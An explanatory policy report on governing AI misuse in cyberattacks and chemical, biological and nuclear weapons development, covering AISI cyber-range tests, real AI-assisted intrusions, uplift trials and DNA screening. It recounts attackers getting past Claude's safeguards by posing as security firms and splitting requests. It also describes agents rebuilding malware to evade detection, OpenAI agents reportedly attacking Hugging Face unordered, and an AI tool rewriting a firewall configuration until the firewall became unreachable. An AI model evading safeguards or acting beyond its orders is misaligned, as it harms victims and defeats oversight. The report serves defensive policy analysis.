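# Governing AI misuse in cyberattacks and weapons development when nuclear-armed states compete

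## What is being governed, and what kinds of rule are available?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can help people break into computer networks and carry out some of the steps in building a weapon. The governance of AI misuse is the set of laws, agreements and technical safeguards that governments and companies use to try to limit that help. Much of it comes from the older fields of computer security, export law, the policing of dangerous materials and nuclear arms control. The two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, are nuclear-armed rivals, and neither can impose rules on the other as it does on its own criminals.

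### Who causes the harm

Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm. The plainest case is criminal. In late June 2026, a suspected ransomware operator (ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays) broke into six organisations, including an Australian energy utility, with the help of Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic. The account comes from one security firm, Gambit Security, as reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026), and the firm had only medium confidence about which criminal operation was behind the intrusions. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon belongs in the same class of private people and groups who break the law and whom most governments would be glad to stop.

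A state's use of AI in its own cyber operations or weapons programmes is a different matter, because it may not count as misuse. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) defines misuse as use that the creators of a technology did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. It gives the example of civilian drones, which now carry AI features that let them navigate on their own and track people and objects. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has declared its opposition to any weaponisation of its products, but armed forces have flown them on a massive scale in Ukraine. That is misuse under this definition, but a defence ministry's use of a model it commissioned for attack is not, because the maker intended that use. Safeguards that depend on a maker's objection therefore cannot prevent it.

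AI systems can also cause harm that nobody ordered. At the Australian utility, the intruder's AI tool tried to change the settings of a firewall, the device that filters traffic into a network. When its commands failed, it downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the result, and the firewall became unreachable. Help Net Security lists this among the AI's mistakes. Boulanin and colleagues class such harm as accidental, whether the system fails or works as designed but has bad side effects. The remedies are mostly engineering measures, such as testing and close supervision, and so differ from the remedies for misuse. But outsiders can find it hard to tell accidents from misuse. A government whose power grid has just gone down may not know whether a criminal, a rival state or a runaway program caused the failure.

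### How an intrusion and a weapons programme proceed

An intruder first needs a way in, often a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. An exploit is the code or method used to take advantage of a flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only those who install it. Some intruders don't need a flaw. Gambit Security also described a criminal operation, Zerofot, that searched the internet for passwords and access keys that people had accidentally left exposed. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, it collected 2,975 keys that it had confirmed worked.

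The first machine an intruder reaches is rarely the one they want, so they next map the network and move through it, gaining wider permissions until they can steal data, lock it or damage something. AI helped at most of these stages in the June intrusions. The operator used it to generate reconnaissance and exploitation commands, identify the important servers, rank one victim's databases by business value, and copy a database out. In an earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 and Boulanin and colleagues recount, criminals also had the model set the ransom amounts and write the threatening notes.

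None of this settles how much the AI mattered. The term for that is uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. A model that repeats what a library book explains provides almost no uplift. Boulanin and colleagues concede that many ordinary things are used for violence, such as the Toyota pick-up trucks that became ISIS's vehicle of choice. They think AI stands out because it lets less skilled people attempt sophisticated attacks, lets attackers work at much larger scale, and may open up new ways of doing harm. The uplift from a given model therefore depends a good deal on who is using it. The same model may save time for an experienced intelligence service and enable a novice to do something they couldn't do before.

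A weapons programme needs more than information about how the weapon works. Someone must also obtain the materials, turn them into a working device, and have a means of delivering it. North Korea's nuclear programme shows how separate these steps can be. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the country may have assembled around 60 warheads and holds enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, for at least 30 more. Missiles take further work, and North Korea displayed new long-range and medium-range systems in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

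AI most directly affects the knowledge needed to develop a weapon. Boulanin and colleagues list a chatbot that tutors someone in weapon design, a biological design tool that someone uses to develop pathogens, and an experiment in which generative AI designed new toxic molecules. AI may also help with delivery, as with the drones. But a designed molecule still has to be made, and that takes physical materials and production that customs officers, suppliers and inspectors can find. A cyberattack can run entirely on ordinary computers, so it needs nothing comparable that they could look for. This is the main reason cyberattacks and weapons development need different rules.

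### Rules, by what they act on

Some rules apply to the AI model itself, mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They may require the developer to test a model before release, build in refusals of dangerous requests, or guard the model against theft. A developer or a law commonly sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Such rules are much less effective for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because users can remove the safeguards. A model's parameters can also become public without the developer's consent. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of Meta's language model LLaMA, which someone leaked on the message board 4chan after Meta tried to limit its distribution.

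Other rules apply to the user. Ordinary criminal law punishes misuse after it happens. Developers can also act beforehand through trusted access, giving a model's most dangerous abilities only to vetted users, such as security teams who look for flaws in order to fix them. This suits AI because the technology is dual-use, meaning that the same ability can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes, and often the only difference is who is using it.

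Rules on chips apply earlier, before a model is trained. An export control is a law that requires a licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals, and in October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on AI chips bound for China. Lamberth and Scharre explain that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Smuggling in a few boxes of chips is not enough, so a control may work even if some get through. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, and chip controls do little about a model that has already spread.

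Rules on physical materials predate AI and apply whether or not AI is involved. Governments license and inspect nuclear material, and they restrict certain chemicals and pathogens. Someone who cannot get the ingredients for a poison cannot make it, whether the recipe came from a chatbot or a textbook.

Governments can also strengthen the target's defences instead of trying to restrain the attacker. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury was working with the country's 11 largest banks to make sure they patched serious flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed in widely used software. Patching doesn't require identifying attackers or getting their consent, and it stops both foreign spies and thieves from using the flaw. How far this approach can go depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares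 the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent an attack.

The last kind of rule governs the conduct of states themselves. These rules may cover peacetime cyber operations or autonomous weapon systems, which once activated select and attack targets without further human action. They may also cover nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which nuclear forces are warned, ordered and restrained. Unlike chip controls and good defences, which hamper a rival without its cooperation, rules on conduct work only if the rival complies.

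### Non-proliferation, arms control and confidence-building

The standard way to sort arms control agreements between states for AI is by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth set out this scheme in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

| Stage in the weapon's life | Kind of measure | Example |
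|---|---|---|
| Access to the underlying technology | Non-proliferation | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Development, production, stockpiling | Ban | Anti-personnel landmines; cluster munitions |
| Numbers held in peacetime | Limitation | New START, between the United States and Russia |
| Use in war | Restriction or prohibition of use | 1907 Hague rule against bombarding undefended cities |

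CNAS classifies all four as arms control, but it helps to separate the first, non-proliferation, which means keeping a capability from those who do not have it. Arms control in the narrower sense is an agreement by which states that have or could have a weapon limit their own development, possession or use of it. America's chip controls are non-proliferation, since the United States gives up some sales but none of its own computing power. A cap on the size of training runs would be arms control if it bound both American and Chinese laboratories.

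Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them on the understanding that states with them would move towards disarmament. SIPRI considers that bargain badly weakened. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and in May the NPT review conference ended without a final document for the third consecutive time.

Lamberth and Scharre think a general attempt to contain AI is unlikely to succeed because the technology is too widespread and has too many civilian uses. They also consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, comparing it to nineteenth-century powers giving up industrialisation. They see more hope in narrow agreements on particular uses. Even these need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. This is hard with software because a state can install a different version after the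 inspectors leave.

States can agree to limits without signing a treaty. They have also restrained themselves through custom, through informal arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of certain missiles, and at times through tacit understandings. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs through a tacit understanding.

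A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or a duty to notify, demands less than any of these. It lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. By November the two governments had a dialogue that covers the testing of advanced models and communication about serious incidents but contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Such an alert could tell a government that the program in its power grid had escaped from a test, but it would not require either side to give up any tools.

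### The states concerned

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. SIPRI estimated the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the usable ones. China has around 620 and is adding warheads faster than any other country.

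The ranking in AI is quite different, with the United States and China far ahead of everyone else, including Russia. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives the best American model a lead of 2.7 per cent as of March 2026, and notes that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, had briefly matched the top American model a year earlier. For AI, the United States would therefore need an agreement with China more than with Russia, its old partner in nuclear arms control. Agreements are easier to reach when few countries have to sign, as is the case now, though open-weight models could increase the number.

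The central difficulty is that states may share an interest in keeping a capability from criminals while wanting it for themselves. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in a foreign ministry's. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the American and Chinese delegations discussed a protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. AsiaOne reports that in an interview during the summit, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI, and said he did not think the two countries would be talking at all if China were ahead.

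## How much does AI now help attackers in cyberspace?

A direct test of how much AI helps attackers would give comparable attackers the same targets and let only some of them use AI. Most of the available evidence is less direct. Government testers and private firms measure what models can do on their own against practice targets, mostly without human defenders. AI companies and security agencies describe real attacks in which they detected AI, so their reports leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

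### Tests on practice networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

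Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In each run, the model starts with access to the network, works without human help, and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

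In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps across its ten runs, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a second range that focuses on industrial control systems. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the model had finished both ranges. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much harder range.

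| Results published (2026) | Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
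| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's count excludes one run that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones doubled between two versions of the model. This matters for rules about testing because a test of an early version can understate the capabilities of the version the developer has later.

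AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean an almost sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

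AISI has almost run out of hard tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how far the newest models have pulled ahead. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the tight token limit that AISI uses to keep scores comparable. AISI also timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, so many of the human times are estimates. The trend before Mythos Preview is more robust, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

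### How far a practice network resembles a real one

The Last Ones is easier to attack than most well-run companies' networks because nobody defends it and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

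Zero Energy partly answers that. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI separated the corporate, management and research systems, protected the internal traffic, and installed software that detects attacks on individual machines. It told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems but gave them no hints about how to do it. The models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

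Several features of the simulation still made the attack easier than it should have been. No security team watched the network, and no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although the models still had no login details. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today.

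Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI could break into a bank whose staff monitor its systems day and night, but it is much more worrying for a business with no such monitoring.

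Other tests have involved real products. While working through a series of challenges set by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. GPT-5.6 Sol had missed some of them, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The company is reporting all the zero-days to the parties concerned.

None of these results measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. An attacker might get further by steering the model, or might be slowed down by its safeguards, which AISI had switched off for its tests. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one such request in twelve would still get through, and attackers can try repeatedly.

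### Attacks on real organisations

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the individual operations that make up an intrusion.

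Human operators chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the attack into small technical requests that each looked harmless.

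This account warrants caution. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of malicious code, that outside researchers could use to check what happened or who did it. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is an inference from the volume and pace of requests, and it measures AI's share of the work rather than uplift. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, and skilled operators could have automated some of the same work without a language model. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

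A later Russian case is easier to corroborate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole email from makers of drone components and used hotel wi-fi to reach the devices of people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described the same hotel method in July 2026, and Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. When security software recognised the group's malicious programs, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) altered and rebuilt them until the software no longer detected them. Security firms have long relied on attackers having to replace their tools each time the old ones become known, and automation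 reduces the work this takes.

Criminals work in similar ways. Anthropic also found several operators it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. The operators took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

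In all these cyber cases, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models, which have stronger safeguards. The recorded attacks are therefore weak evidence of what criminals could do with a model that solves Zero Energy. They may also be a poor sample of attacks with weaker models. Anthropic sees only the use of its own systems, so it would miss an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. It also catches only some of the misuse of its systems, and it chose these cases because they were notable.

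Government reports cover victims whatever model the attacker used, but give less detail. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Many involved software frameworks that connect a model to conventional hacking tools, so that it can plan a step, examine the result and try again. Some attacks disabled services or compromised systems. The attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The tools instead made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The agency counted 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Those totals include attacks of every kind, so they cannot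 show how many would have failed without AI.

### Working out who, or what, was responsible

In late November 2026 an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits and pensions. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that it was "an AI-enabled attack", citing "the speed and nature of the activity" (LBC, *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*). He did not say what the AI had done. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that when he spoke, the government had not disclosed how the attackers got in, whether AI helped human operators or ran the intrusion itself, or who was responsible. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because conventional automated tools are also fast.

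Identifying the attacker has also become harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated operation against many victims as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic's investigators no longer consider sophistication a reliable signal, because they have seen a lone hacktivist, criminals and a state service each sustain campaigns that until recently would have needed many skilled people. A government that assumes only a rival state could have carried out an attack may therefore accuse the wrong party.

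AI agents sometimes attack targets that no person chose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, although nobody had ordered them to. Investigators often narrow down suspects by asking who stood to gain, but that helps little when nobody ordered the attack. The best evidence of what the agents were doing may be the developer's own records, which the victim can't see without the developer's cooperation. This would be a serious problem between rival states. If a Chinese ministry traced an intrusion to an American company's agents, it would have reason to suspect an American operation and little means of checking an assurance that the agents had acted without orders.

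### Speed, number of targets and skill

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and at larger scale. The gain in speed is the easiest to see. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, too fast for a security team that checks its alerts the next morning.

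Attackers can reach more targets because one operator can supervise many machines. A French-speaking criminal used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. Another attacker broke into a software supplier and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, then collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Smaller organisations used to have some protection because they were obscure or their systems were too unusual to be worth an intruder's time. That protection weakens when studying one more system takes almost no effort.

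The evidence on skill is more mixed. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, summarises Anthropic's findings as showing that state hackers have lost their skill advantage over lone criminals, and mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation to produce exploits. This and the NCSC's finding that AI tools gave attackers nothing new can both be true, because AI may let a lone operator do what a team could already do without making new kinds of attack possible. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Someone still has to pick targets, organise the agents and notice when the results are false.

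Attackers also need access to a capable model, and they can steal that access. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took victims' keys to AI services during several intrusions. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, so this activity would have appeared in the AI provider's records under a legitimate customer's account.

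## Does AI make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to build, and can the steps be controlled?

For biological weapons, researchers have directly compared laboratory work done with and without AI, a kind of test that research on cyberattacks mostly lacks. The laboratory is where a would-be attacker would have to turn instructions into a living virus. There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle has long been obtaining nuclear material rather than knowing how to build a weapon.

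### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests.

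Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is used in gene therapy and causes no known disease. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced which sample.

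The researchers chose their main measure in advance: how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A gap of one person is not evidence of a difference in either direction. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

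Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true figure, given the model and the data) of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It is consistent, though, with their finding that people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

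The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes it unlikely that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a typical student into a competent virologist in eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, which could matter if many people tried.

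### Newer models and trained users

The participants may have struggled because they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by watching and practising, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work. Another possible explanation is that the models gave bad advice. They often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and a later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND also found frequent errors, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because a better model can fix bad advice but can do less about a lack of practical skill.

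Models have improved a good deal since the trial. The newest ones in it, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its final weeks. Scores on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about failed experiments, give some idea of the pace. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that experts scored about 22 per cent and the best model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

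Among studies that involve no laboratory work, earlier ones found that AI had almost no effect, while a study of mid-2025 models found a large one. Chan and colleagues describe two of the earlier studies. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant improvement over the internet. In a RAND exercise, AI made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which expert scores existed.

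That study's sample was small, with ten people without a science background answering the written questions and 47 people with one doing the programming tasks. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. Chan and colleagues caution against comparing uplift figures from such different tests. The contrast is still notable, since models of the same generation quadrupled accuracy in computer-based tests but had no clear effect on laboratory work.

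Novices are also only some of the people who might misuse a model, and a trial of undergraduates doesn't measure how much the others would gain. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In one experiment that OpenAI ran with a biosecurity start-up, GPT-5 devised a change that made a routine method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and the experiment was harmless, but only a working laboratory could use a gain of this kind. A state's weapons scientists would probably gain less in relative terms because they already know so much. Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more for these scientists, since they also have specialist staff, private data and advanced equipment.

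### How worried experts are

Experts disagree about what these findings mean for the risk of an attack. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps substantially with research and planning, but that most of the later steps are physical and require practised skill. If seven steps must all succeed and each has a 50 per cent chance, the attempt has less than a 1 per cent chance of success.

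Because the chances multiply, small gains at each step can also matter. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50 to 70 per cent, about the 1.4-fold gain in the trial's pooled estimate, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8 to about 8 per cent. Olvera's conclusion therefore depends on AI helping little with most steps, which some researchers doubt. Hindustan Times reports that two RAND scientists showed in December 2025 that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of assembling poliovirus RNA. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, replies that getting from genetic material to a deadly agent takes far more than putting the molecule into cells.

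Forecasters overestimated how well both groups in the laboratory trial would do. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They also predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought a lack of laboratory skill was only one of the things that prevent such outbreaks.

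A lack of motive also limits the risk. David Manheim, who founded a research association on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will supply that expertise to people who already have the motive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule this out.

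### Designing a poison on a computer

In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a drug-discovery company published the best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons. Their software normally proposed new drugs and marked down molecules it predicted to be toxic. They reversed the scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours, the program produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, these included VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents, and thousands of similar structures that the program predicted to be even more toxic.

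Urbina and colleagues did not make or test any of the molecules. Their experiment shows how easily someone can redirect a design tool, but not that any of the new poisons would work. It also left out the steps after design, which include finding a way to make the substance, buying the ingredients and handling the materials safely. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes the long-standing restrictions on certain compounds and their precursors. Those restrictions still apply to someone who has a list of new molecules, although a molecule that needs only unrestricted ingredients might avoid them.

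### Why the physical steps need rules of their own

Rules on materials apply whatever the source of the design. This matters most in biology, where developers have already released many specialised design tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The researchers examined some of these closely, and 61.5 per cent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

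Safeguards inside such tools may not last, and nobody can recall a tool once it is public. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later gave the model some of the missing ability by training it further on those viruses.

A genetic design must be made into a molecule before it can do harm, and most laboratories buy their DNA from a company. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this step "a key choke point". But some routes to a pathogen bypass it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and an attacker might also steal a pathogen from a laboratory.

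### Screening orders for DNA

To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If it finds something suspicious, it may question the customer, refuse the order or report it to the authorities. A 2024 American framework also directed manufacturers to keep records, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

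Gene synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. In 2009, leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The checks had limits from the start. In a 2017 study, scientists recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not harm people, from DNA they had bought legally. The consortium raised no alarm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

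AI has since exposed a weakness in the database check. Protein-design software can change a protein's sequence so that it looks different but might still do the same thing. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, which missed thousands of them, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*.

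The researchers then worked with the companies on a fix. The updated systems caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. All of the variants were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked as real proteins. An attacker would not know either, and would have to make and test several, risking detection with each order.

The repair deals with altered versions of known dangers. Predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous will be harder, according to one scientist whose reaction the Science Media Centre published. Attackers' tools are also improving. In a test reported by Chan and colleagues, every AI agent did better than the median human expert at several tasks, including evading synthesis screening. Companies will probably have to keep updating their systems as long as design tools improve.

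### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026 the United States began requiring researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The government is phasing in the requirement over 340 days. *New US rules on synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), citing coverage in the journal Science, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the change from a voluntary practice to one that somebody checks.

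The experts in Wang's report also list gaps:

- The rule does not bind researchers who have no federal funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will nonetheless screen everyone.
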